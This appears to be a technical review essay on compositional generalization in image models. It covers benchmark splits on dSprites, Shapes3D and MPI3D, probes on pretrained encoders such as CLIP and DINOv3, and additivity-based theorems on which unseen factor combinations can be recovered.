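Two studies from 2026 found the same pattern in other kinds of systems. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) used three sets of rendered scenes (CLEVRTex, Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C), each with easy, medium and hard versions that differ in how varied the training data is. With every image encoder tested, less variety raised accuracy on familiar combinations and lowered it on a fixed set of unseen ones. Madan and colleagues had found both effects.

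*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* tests whether image generators can draw unseen combinations of colour and shape. The researchers trained them on 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images in total and varied how many combinations those images covered, with every individual colour and shape appearing at least once. Spreading the images over more combinations helped more than adding images of the same ones. Because these models generate pictures rather than describe them, the agreement with classification results suggests that the effect does not depend on classification.

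### Why Shapes3D looked easy in 2021

On Shapes3D, the grid produces large failures, but nearly every model in the 2021 benchmark had a composition score close to 1.00. In the basic grid setting, the network trains on six of the nine pairings of three sizes and three colours, whereas the benchmark's training set has 153,408 images covering all 80 pairings of the dataset's eight sizes and ten object colours.

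The benchmark withholds only four-way combinations on Shapes3D, so the training data include all 1,322 pairs of values across the six factors. Coverage is therefore 100% on any two-factor grid, well inside the third phase, and Uselis and colleagues would predict the good scores.

The MPI3D results are also consistent with this. The training set covers 28% of the pairs of arm positions, and most positions on one axis occur with only 15% of those on the other. Networks trained at that level of coverage do poorly on the grid, as the MPI3D networks did in the benchmark. The comparison is loose, because R² and accuracy measure different things and the L-shaped training set is less balanced than the grid.

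dSprites does not fit so neatly:

| Image set | Factors whose joint combinations are new | Share of those combinations in training | Share of all pairs in training | Composition score of the plain CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Three colours and viewing angle | 32% | 100% | 1.00 |
| dSprites | Rotation and two positions | 26% | 100% | 0.33 |
| MPI3D | Two arm positions | 28% | 66% | 0.35 |

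The dSprites training set also contains every pair of values, but the plain CNN scored only 0.33, or 0.53 without the ambiguous rotations. For this network, covering every pair was therefore enough on Shapes3D but not on dSprites. CoordConv, however, scored 0.99 on dSprites without the ambiguous rotations.

The difference probably comes from how the factors combine to make the picture, which Montero and colleagues also found to matter. A heart's rotation and its horizontal and vertical position together determine which pixels it covers, so a network that has learned rotation only at some positions has to transfer it to others.

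dSprites has 737,280 combinations of factor values but only 4,538 pairs of values. As factors are added, the number of combinations grows exponentially, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of factors. If networks needed to see only most pairs, a modest, well-chosen training set could be enough. The dSprites scores suggest that seeing most pairs is enough for factors that affect separate parts of an image, while factors that act on the same pixels may need broader coverage or a network built to separate them.

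## Do realistic images and newer pretrained models change the result?

A network pretrained on a huge collection of photographs may already have seen many of the combinations that a small training set leaves out, so Uselis and colleagues tested four pretrained networks on their two-factor grid. All four did better on unseen combinations than a ResNet-50 trained from random weights. None was perfect, and all improved as the training set covered more of the grid.

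Two of the four models are ResNet-50s. One learned to name the objects in ImageNet photographs, and the other, DINO, learned without labels to produce matching codes for different views of the same picture. The remaining two are large vision transformers. DINOv2 also learned without labels, while CLIP learned to match images with their captions.

Uselis and colleagues froze each pretrained network and trained only a probe on its codes. They trained the probe only on the seen combinations, so its accuracy on the others is a composition score. In their from-scratch experiments, they had trained the probe on every combination to check whether a code held the information at all. They tried a linear probe and small networks with one or two hidden layers, and chose the best on the test images, as they had for the networks trained from scratch.

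### Two combinations per value

Uselis and colleagues first tested how close the networks come to a linearly factored code, for which two training combinations per value are enough. With four colours and four shapes, there are eight training combinations. One averages the codes of the images in each combination, subtracts the average over the whole training set, and gets eight equations of the form

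code(red, heart) = u(red) + v(heart)

with eight unknown vectors. The paper claims that these equations have a single solution, which is not quite right, since one could add the same vector to every colour and subtract it from every shape without changing any sum. A further condition, that the vectors of each factor add up to zero, removes this freedom. To classify a new image, the researchers compare its code with the vectors they have found.

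| Image set | Factors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites (hearts) | Size, rotation | DINOv2 is the best of the four |
| Shapes3D | Object size, object colour | CLIP is the best on colour |
| Coloured MNIST | Digit, colour | CLIP is the best on colour |
| PUG | Animal, background | All four exceed 90% on background; DINOv2 is the best on the animal |
| MPI3D photographs | Object shape, object colour | All four are almost perfect on colour and worse on shape |

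In each of the first four sets, the best network exceeded 90% on at least one factor. DINOv2 was generally stronger on shape and geometry, while CLIP was stronger on colour.

As with networks trained from scratch, the easy factors are mostly colours and backgrounds. Pretraining has not removed this difference between factors.

### Probes that train on more combinations

The second test drops the assumption about sums and trains the best probe on a growing share of the grid. The table gives the accuracy on FSprites, the set of irregular outlines, for a linear probe and then for one with two hidden layers.

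| Frozen network | 25% of combinations seen | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 59 / 55 | 67 / 65 | 75 / 75 | 79 / 82 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 60 / 67 | 71 / 80 | 76 / 88 | 80 / 92 |
| DINOv2 | 68 / 70 | 78 / 83 | 84 / 91 | 86 / 95 |
| CLIP | 61 / 64 | 70 / 74 | 75 / 79 | 76 / 84 |

A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on 93% of the combinations scored 80%. The best probe on DINOv2 beat it by 15 points, but the best probe on the ImageNet network beat it by only 2. With linear probes, CLIP and the ImageNet network did slightly worse than the network trained from scratch. So the benefit of pretraining depends heavily on the network. The two pretrained ResNet-50s have the same design, so the 10-point difference between their best scores with 93% of the combinations must come from how they were pretrained.

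Coverage matters about as much as the choice of network. DINOv2 scored 70% with a quarter of the grid, less than the ImageNet network scored with three quarters. Uselis and colleagues conclude that pretraining is no substitute for varied training data. That seems right for these outlines, though FSprites is unusually hard.

### Had the networks already seen the "unseen" combinations?

The researchers chose the probe's training images but not the encoder's pretraining data. The millions of images used to pretrain CLIP may include a blue seven even if the probe's training images do not. In that case, the test measures whether a new readout transfers across combinations, not whether the whole system can handle something outside its training support.

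Failure is therefore stronger evidence than success. If a probe on CLIP correctly names an unseen combination of colour and digit, we can't tell whether CLIP's code extends to new combinations or already covered this one. If the probe fails, CLIP's code was not good enough even with the advantage of pretraining.

FSprites partly avoids the problem because Uselis and colleagues drew its outlines for their 2025 study, after all four networks had been released. The exact shapes can't have been in the pretraining data, although similar ones may have been. dSprites and Shapes3D have been public since 2017 and 2018, so their images could have been in pretraining data collected from the web.

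To test large-scale pretraining cleanly, researchers would have to remove chosen combinations from the image collection before training. That would mean finding every picture of a melted apple, for example, among hundreds of millions.

### DINOv3 on the benchmark's own images

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested CLIP and DINOv3, a 2025 successor to DINOv2, on dSprites, Shapes3D and the realistic renderings of MPI3D. They took the two factors with the most values, numbered those values, and withheld from training every combination whose two numbers have an odd sum. On a grid, the training and test combinations alternate like the white and black squares of a chessboard.

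They also changed the labels, which removed several of the benchmark's flaws. They represented each hue and rotation by its sine and cosine and left out factors without a natural order, such as the object colours of MPI3D. The linear probes predicted the remaining numbers and were scored by R².

| Image set | DINOv3, random split | DINOv3, chessboard | CLIP, chessboard | Untrained DINOv3, chessboard | Raw pixels, random split |
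|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Shapes3D | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| MPI3D, rendered | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The probes lost almost nothing on the withheld combinations. This does not necessarily overturn the 2021 result on MPI3D, because the chessboard split is a much easier test than the L-shaped split used then. In the chessboard split, every combination of arm positions one step from a withheld one is in the training set, and the two arm positions are practically uncorrelated. Running the same probes on the L-shaped split would show how much DINOv3 has improved on the older networks.

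The low scores on dSprites have another cause. For the ambiguous squares and ellipses, the best guess for the sine and cosine of the rotation is 0. If the score is a plain average over the five predicted numbers, no readout could exceed about 0.73. DINOv3 scores far below that even on familiar combinations, and lower than a linear probe on the pixels of a shrunken image. An encoder trained on photographs apparently represents the exact position of a small white shape only weakly.

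### What a successful probe proves

On Shapes3D, a probe on a DINOv3 with random weights scored as well as one on the pretrained network. So a high probe score does not show that an encoder has learned anything about the factors.

Kutluozen and colleagues explain this with a classical result about random features. If an image passes through enough random functions of a suitable kind, some weighted sum of the outputs will approximate almost any smooth property of the image, and a linear probe finds the weights. The number of functions needed grows in proportion to the number of factors. The theorem concerns very large numbers of features, though, and training still matters at the sizes people use. On drawings of people and animals, a probe on DINOv3 predicted the positions with an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.66 for an untrained copy.

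To tell the cases apart, they also run the prediction backwards, from the factors z to the code f(x):

reverse R² = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

W and μ are the best linear fit. Suppose a code has 100 numbers of equal variance. Two are the horizontal and vertical position, and the other 98 are unrelated to position. A probe recovers the position perfectly, but the position explains only 2 of the 100 numbers, so the reverse R² is 0.02. A low value means that most of the code's variation comes from something else, which may affect the probe when the combinations or the style of the images change.

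On the drawn scenes, the reverse R² was 0.19 for the medium-sized DINOv3 and 0.02 for its untrained copy. A few factors can explain only part of a varied code, so a second score divides the reverse R² by the highest value that any set of that many factors could reach. DINOv3 reaches about a third of that maximum. The larger versions of DINOv3 predicted positions better than the smaller ones, but positions accounted for a smaller share of their code.

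Low values are not necessarily a defect, because, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge, a general-purpose encoder should represent much besides the factors a researcher picks. High values can also be misleading. On dSprites and Shapes3D, untrained DINOv3 networks had a far higher reverse R² than the pretrained one, because a few factors account for much of the pixel variation in such plain images.

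### Do newer encoders have the structure that composition needs?

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* derives the structure a code must have for linear probes to handle every new combination. Its main theorem covers factors with two values each and probes trained by gradient descent on a standard classification loss. The probes must be right on all combinations and give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they learned from. One permitted set is very small, with a single combination plus others that each differ from it in one factor. Under these conditions, the code must be a sum of one vector per factor value, and changes in different factors must move the code in perpendicular directions.

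For example, suppose we train a size probe on small hearts, large hearts and small squares. Gradient descent places the probe's boundary halfway along the shortest line between the small and large examples. If turning a heart into a square also moves the code slightly towards the small end of the size direction, the probe will underestimate the size of a large square. A probe trained mostly on squares would have a different boundary. If the shape and size directions are at right angles, shape has no effect on the size probe.

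The paper then measures how closely existing encoders fit this description, including CLIP, three generations of DINO, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The SigLIP models, like CLIP, learned from images and captions. On a scale where 1 means a perfect sum, the encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on PUG, dSprites and MPI3D, while untrained networks scored between 0.12 and 0.42. The average cosine similarity between vectors of different factors was about 0.1 for the pretrained encoders and 0.32 for an untrained network, where 0 is a right angle. Scores were similar across model families, which gives little sign that the newer encoders have closed the gap.

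A shortage of dimensions does not explain the imperfect structure. The paper proves that k factors need at least k dimensions, however many values each factor has, and that k can be enough. Its dSprites images have six factors, so six dimensions can be enough for them, and the medium-sized DINOv3 has 768.

These scores look better than the reverse R² because the paper first discards the parts of the code that the probes do not use. The scores measure how well the factors add up within the remaining part, regardless of how much of the code it makes up, so both findings can be true of the same encoder.

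Encoders with a higher sum score were also more accurate on unseen combinations in all three image sets. This fits the theorem, but the accuracy test is easy. The probes train on 10% of all combinations and are tested on another 10%, and no block of combinations is withheld, so the design is closer to the benchmark's random split than to its composition split. On the full MPI3D set, each test image would have 93 others that differ from it in a single factor, and about nine of them would be in the training set.

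### More realistic scenes

The images in *PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023) are photorealistic and synthetic, and researchers can control their contents. All four pretrained networks recognised the backgrounds well in new pairings, so realism alone does not make composition hard. The photographs in MPI3D lead to the same conclusion for colour.

Pretraining is more useful on realistic images. On Shapes3D, an untrained DINOv3 matched the pretrained one. On CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, Kutluozen and colleagues measured an R² of 0.39 for the pretrained network and 0.07 for the untrained one. The CelebA test withheld no combinations, but it suggests that tests on simple drawings underestimate what pretraining contributes.

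Photorealistic scenes also let researchers vary factors that dSprites lacks. *What makes domain generalization hard?* (Madan, You and colleagues, 2022) introduced SemanticDG, which contains 15 versions of the same indoor scenes that differ in lighting, materials or viewpoint. Their geometry, layout and camera parameters follow ScanNet, a 3D dataset. Recognition models handled new lighting easily but struggled with new materials and viewpoints, while people did equally well on all three.

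As in the study of 85,000 models, the networks did not have to report what had changed, so the result shows which factors they can ignore. New materials probably hurt because they replace the colours and textures that networks use to recognise surfaces, whereas new lighting leaves much of the texture in place. The researchers improved on earlier methods by more than 18% with a vision transformer that also uses the surrounding scene. They trained it to produce similar representations when materials or viewpoint change. The weakness of the 2022 models was therefore due at least partly to their methods.

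Kutluozen and colleagues (2026) made a similar change to drawn scenes in an experiment on DINOv3. They rendered the same layouts in an underwater style and a Wild West style, trained a probe to predict positions in one style, and tested it on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. For an untrained network, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.23. The position information in DINOv3's features partly carries over to a new style, but a probe trained in one style is not reliable in another.

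In scenes with several objects, a model must also represent which properties belong to which object. With a single drawn face, a probe on DINOv3 recovered all nine geometric properties with a correlation of at least 0.98. With two faces, listed from left to right, the R² for each property stayed below about 0.45, partly because a linear probe must also determine which face is on the left.

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* uses models that work more like a multimodal assistant, because they receive codes from DINOv2 or SigLIP 2 together with a question about a scene of several objects. It finds that varied training scenes matter, but this is only weak evidence about large assistants because its question-answering models are small and learned from the researchers' own scenes.

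### Withheld ranges

Extrapolation was the hardest test in 2021, and Kutluozen and colleagues include a small version of it for DINOv3. They drew smiley faces with 15 adjustable properties and restricted the range of one property in the probe's training images. One version trained the probe on half of the range and tested it on the other half, while the other trained it on part of the range and tested it outside that part. They call the first a test of compositional generalization, but both are extrapolation splits because they withhold values instead of combinations.

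For face radius, a linear probe on DINOv3's features scored an R² of 0.96 outside its training range, compared with 0.20 on an untrained network. A probe that trained on the middle half of a range and predicted the nearest training value everywhere else would score about 0.86. The linear probe therefore seems to keep tracking size well past the sizes it trained on. Schott and colleagues had found that a readout can extrapolate when it receives the true factor values, and for face size DINOv3 appears to provide something close to them.

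The probe was less successful on colour. It extrapolated well on skin brightness, but the R² was negative for both the pretrained and the untrained network on skin hue, a circular factor that a linear probe can't follow. On skin saturation, the untrained network did better than DINOv3 in every version of the test, including the one with no withheld range.

The success with radius doesn't answer the 2021 question, because DINOv3 has presumably seen faces of every size. Only the probe had to extrapolate, and it had to predict only one simple property of a large object. Still, if a pretrained encoder already represents the full range of a factor along a nearly straight line, a practical workaround is to train a readout on part of that range and use it on the rest. Developers would have to check this for each factor, since the same encoder failed on hue.

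## Can any model be expected to succeed outside its training data?

MPI3D's composition split withholds 1,156 of the 1,600 pairs of arm positions. A model that reports the horizontal position correctly for every training pair could still give any of 40 answers for each withheld pair. This allows 40¹¹⁵⁶ different sets of answers, a number with more than 1,800 digits. All of them fit the training images perfectly, but only one is right on the whole grid. More images of the training pairs would not rule out any of the others.

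The random split has the same gap in principle, but a model can fill it by treating similar images alike. Most images in the withheld block are too different from the training images for that, so a model needs a stronger assumption, one about how the factors combine. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) make the same point about image generators in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*. Even a generator that separates the factors perfectly on the training images may be wrong on other images, unless one restricts the kind of function it can compute.

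### Filling a table from one row and one column

The easiest assumption to work through is additivity, though there are others, such as the built-in symmetry that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) use in *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift*. Let f(a, b) be a quantity that depends on two factors, and suppose that each factor makes its own contribution:

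f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b)

Then one row a₀ and one column b₀ determine every other cell:

f(a, b) = f(a, b₀) + f(a₀, b) − f(a₀, b₀)

The right-hand side is g(a) + h(b₀) + g(a₀) + h(b) − g(a₀) − h(b₀), and everything except g(a) + h(b) cancels. In this table, we know the first row and the first column, and the formula gives the cells in brackets:

| | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
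| a = 2 | 4 | (7) | (5) |
| a = 3 | 9 | (12) | (10) |

For example, f(3, 2) = 9 + 5 − 2 = 12.

Now suppose that the factors also interact, and that the true rule has an extra term (a − 1)(b − 1). This term is zero in the first row and the first column, so the five known cells stay the same, but all four of the others change:

| | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| a = 2 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
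| a = 3 | 9 | 14 | 14 |

Both tables match the five known cells, and so would a table with any multiple of the extra term. If we also knew that f(2, 2) = 8, we could rule out the additive rule, but we still couldn't determine the other three cells.

### Where additivity has to hold

The L-shaped training set on MPI3D contains six full rows and six full columns of the grid of arm positions. One of each would be enough under additivity, which is 79 cells out of the L's 444. The surplus lets a researcher check whether some quantity is additive within the L. It can't reveal an interaction that starts outside the L, such as

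max(a − 5, 0) × max(b − 5, 0)

With positions numbered from 0, this term is zero on every training cell and positive on every withheld one.

Whether additivity is plausible depends on what f measures. If f is pixel brightness, additivity fails for the position of a single object. For example, if we predict a picture of one white dot at (3, 3) from pictures with the dot at (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1), the formula gives white dots at (3, 1) and (1, 3), a negative brightness at (1, 1), and nothing at (3, 3). The networks of Liang and colleagues similarly drew multiple dots for unseen positions. For the floor and wall colours in Shapes3D, the formula gives almost the right picture, because the two colours affect different pixels.

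But f can also be a number in a network's internal code, and that code can be additive even when the pixels are not. For example, a code that consists of just the dot's two coordinates is additive. Composition therefore requires an additive code, not additive pixels. In the experiments of Uselis and colleagues, ordinary training produced a strongly additive code only at high coverage.

### Why additivity does not settle extrapolation

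Suppose the whole third row of the table is missing. Then g(3) appears in none of the known cells, so it could be anything. With additivity, a single cell from the third row would determine the other two, but an extrapolation split withholds every image with the new value from training.

To fill the row, we need an assumption about g itself. The first column starts 2, 4. The next number would be 6 if g rises in equal steps, or 8 if the column doubles, but in the table it is 9. Equal steps are a reasonable guess for the position of a robot arm. The object colours in MPI3D are numbered arbitrarily, so no such rule exists for them.

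Interpolation has the same gap, but a missing value in the middle has known values on both sides, which limit how wrong a guess can be if g changes smoothly.

### Guarantees for image generators

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, extend this reasoning to pictures in which objects can hide each other. They describe an image as the result of two steps. Component functions φ₁ to φ_K each draw one part from its own factors, and a composition function C puts the parts together:

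f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

If C is addition, this is the additive table with pictures in the cells. Wiedemer and colleagues prove that a generator which matches the training images also matches every new combination, given some smoothness conditions, one known starting point and the following:

- The generator uses the true composition function C.
- Every value of each component occurs in training.
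- The training images together reveal each component completely, so an object that is half hidden in one image must show its other half in another.

They tested this on images of two simple shapes. In training, one shape stayed in a base state while the other varied freely, which corresponds to one row and one column of the table. The shape in front had two base states, so that the one behind it would be fully visible at some point. The networks received the true factor values and drew the picture. An ordinary network had an R² of 0.948 on familiar combinations and −0.50 over the whole space. A network of similar size that drew the shapes separately and then combined them scored 0.957 and 0.951. The ordinary network scored 0.931 when it trained on random samples from the whole space, which shows that it could draw the full range of pictures.

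When Wiedemer and colleagues left out some horizontal positions of one shape, the second network failed exactly at those positions. Their theorem does not address interpolation or extrapolation, which they treat as separate problems. They also tried a version with transparent layers, which still scored 0.979 despite breaking the third condition, so their conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

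The first condition is hard to meet in the 2021 benchmark. Each component in the experiment is a whole object, but dSprites and MPI3D have only one object per image and recombine its properties. One could treat shape and position as components, but C would then have to draw a given shape at a given place, so a network that used the true C would contain much of the renderer.

Lachapelle and colleagues train a model on images without labels. It encodes each image and rebuilds it with an additive decoder, which adds together pictures that each depend on a separate block of the code. In one experiment, the images show two balls at various heights. The training set is L-shaped because it leaves out the quarter of the grid of height combinations where both balls are in the upper half. Unlike an ordinary decoder, the additive decoder could draw both balls in the upper half.

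The researchers also scored out of 100 how closely the codes followed the true heights. On the withheld images, the additive model averaged 89.5 over ten runs and the ordinary one 73.7, although both had rebuilt the training images with very little error.

Their proof requires the training support to be connected, and the score dropped in experiments that broke this condition. The proof also doesn't cover images in which one object hides another, or factors that vary in discrete steps. All the factors in the benchmark are discrete, but this may not matter much in practice because 40 arm positions come close to a continuous range.

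A more serious problem is that the theorem guarantees separation between blocks but not between the factors within a block. When the balls could also move sideways, the two coordinates of each ball formed one block. MPI3D has a single object, and its composition split recombines that object's two coordinates. The theorem therefore does not cover the split on which the 2021 models failed most clearly.

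### Two combinations per value

Recognition models can rely on additivity in their internal code instead of in the pixels. Uselis and colleagues prove that two training combinations per value are then enough to generalize to unseen combinations, provided the code is exactly additive and two other conditions hold. With two factors of n values each, the 2n value vectors must span 2n − 1 dimensions, so that no value's vector is a mixture of the others beyond one unavoidable overlap. The training set must also have the same number of images for each combination.

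The number two is not enough by itself. Here is a training set for four colours and four shapes in which every value occurs in exactly two combinations:

| | Square | Ellipse | Heart | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | training | training | test | test |
| Green | training | training | test | test |
| Blue | test | test | training | training |
| White | test | test | training | training |

The training combinations form two separate blocks. Suppose for simplicity that the code is a single number. If we add 10 to the numbers for blue and white and subtract 10 from those for heart and star, the code for a blue heart stays the same, and so do all the other training codes. But the code for a red heart drops by 10 and the code for a blue square rises by 10. The training images therefore don't determine the offset between the two blocks, so they don't determine the codes for any of the eight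 test combinations.

The proof by Uselis and colleagues avoids this problem because it assumes the wrap-around grid from their experiments, which links all the values in a single loop: red, ellipse, green, heart, blue, star, white, square and back to red. If we shift the vector for red, we have to shift every other vector to compensate, and those shifts cancel in every sum, so the objection does not affect their experimental results. But their proposition specifies only the number of combinations per value, so a reader who applied it to the two blocks would get the wrong answer.

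The training combinations have to link all the values, but a value does not always have to occur in two of them. If red occurs with every shape and every colour occurs with the square, seven combinations determine the whole grid, even though green, blue, white, ellipse, heart and star occur only once each.

The condition on dimensions may be harder to satisfy. For the two arm axes of MPI3D, the vectors would have to span 79 dimensions. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* reports that factors with a natural order usually take up four dimensions or fewer in the pretrained encoders it covers. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can break down as the number of values grows, and they expect that future work can relax it. The assumption seems stronger than the benchmark needs, because a model that outputs the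 arm position as a number could get the position from a single direction in the code.

### Which new combinations are within reach

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, give a general rule for the combinations that a classifier can recover. Their main example is Waterbirds, a set of images that show a waterbird or a landbird against water or land. If the training set lacks waterbirds on land, one can still write the missing group in terms of the other three:

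(waterbird, land) = (waterbird, water) + (landbird, land) − (landbird, water)

Mahajan and colleagues generalize the formula from the additive table. They write each combination as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each factor value that is present. The discrete affine hull is the set of all combinations whose lists are weighted sums of training lists, with weights that add up to 1. Assuming that each factor adds a separate term to the logarithm of an image's probability, they prove that if a model of this form is correct on the training combinations, it is correct on the whole hull. They also prove that no guarantee is possible outside the hull.

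The rule explains the two blocks. To build a red heart, the weights in the upper block would have to add up to 1 to include red once, but to 0 to leave out squares and ellipses. It also rules out values that never occur in training, because their entry is zero in every training list and no weighted sum of zeros equals 1. A method that uses only this kind of additivity therefore cannot extrapolate or interpolate.

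The composition splits pass easily. For k factors with n values each, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* gives the minimum number of combinations as 1 + k(n − 1), which is one starting combination plus every combination that differs from it in one factor. With different numbers of values per factor, we add up the values minus one:

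| Set | Combinations needed under additivity | Combinations in the composition training set |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 52 | 153,408 |
| MPI3D | 94 | 287,712 |
| dSprites | 109 | 192,312 |

All three training sets contain the necessary combinations. On MPI3D, for example, if an image has both arm positions at 0, changing any single factor leaves at least one of them at 0, so the result is still a training image.

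The benchmark also fails to meet a condition of Mahajan and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that every combination could produce every possible image with some probability, however small. A renderer produces exactly one image for each list of factor values. The photographs in MPI3D contain some camera noise, but not nearly enough to make an arm on the left look like an arm on the right. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to these datasets, although its rule about combinations agrees with the additive table.

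The theorem also leads to a practical method. A classifier trained to predict whole combinations of factor values gives zero probability to combinations missing from its training data. Mahajan and colleagues instead train a classifier that adds up one score per factor value, plus an offset for each training combination, and then calculate offsets for the unseen combinations. They report that this method was more robust than earlier ones on standard datasets.

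### Does ordinary training find the additive solution?

A network in the benchmark has no built-in reason to add up separate contributions, so it might fit the training images in some other way. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, study this question for kernel models, which apply a fixed transformation to the input and train only a linear readout on top. These models approximate very wide neural networks. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many factor values they share. They show that the prediction for a training input with two factors has the form

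f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last term is specific to each pair and lets the model fit any training data. For a pair that did not occur in training, this term is absent, so the prediction is purely additive.

Some tasks are therefore impossible for such a model. It can't learn from A = B and B = C that A = C, because whether two items match is not a sum of separate contributions from each. The benchmark's tasks don't have this problem. For example, the arm's vertical position contributes zero to its horizontal position, so an additive model could predict the horizontal position correctly.

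The model may still fail, because the pair term can absorb part of what the other two terms should learn. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this memorization leak. It is easy to reproduce with the additive table by training on the cells f(1, 1) = 2, f(2, 1) = 4 and f(1, 2) = 5, using a model with one weight for each factor value and one for each training pair. Gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which predicts about 3.3 for f(2, 2) instead of the correct 7. The weights for a = 2 and b = 2 are too small because the weights for the pairs (2, 1) and (1, 2) account for part of those cells' values, and these pair weights don't contribute to the prediction for (2, 2). Without the pair weights, the same procedure predicts exactly 7.

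The other failure they identify, shortcut bias, is a form of shortcut learning. The correlation between the two arm positions in the L could cause it.

In experiments, the theory also captured the behaviour of convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers on tasks with similarly structured data. But its assumption about similarity does not fit the benchmark's images. A heart in column 10 overlaps with one in column 11 but not with one in column 30, although both pairs of images share the same number of factor values. The two failures could well occur in the benchmark, but the theory can't predict how large they would be.

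*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves that a trained readout needs an additive code with perpendicular directions for different factors, and that such a code is sufficient. The sufficiency result fills a gap in the earlier result about two combinations per value, which shows how to calculate a correct readout from the code but not that gradient descent would find it. The proof of that earlier result also treats the two factors' directions as perpendicular, which does not follow from its assumptions. A calculated readout doesn't need that property, but the 2026 theorem shows that a trained one does.

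The theorem covers training sets that are random samples of just over half of all combinations, and training sets made of a starting combination plus one change per factor. The paper lists the training sets of Schott and colleagues as random samples of 70% of the combinations, but the benchmark's composition training sets contain between 26% and 32% of the combinations and are not random. They contain a set of the second kind, so the requirement for an additive and perpendicular code is relevant to them, at least as an idealisation.

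These theorems all concern a readout on a fixed code. The researchers acknowledge that in practice the encoder also learns from a single, limited dataset. In the benchmark, a supervised network has to learn its code from the L itself, and none of the theorems shows that gradient descent on the L would produce an additive code for the withheld block. In the paper's synthetic experiments, networks trained from scratch did develop additive and perpendicular codes, especially as the number of factors grew. That is encouraging for image sets with many factors, but the models that failed on MPI3D had already trained on images with seven factors.
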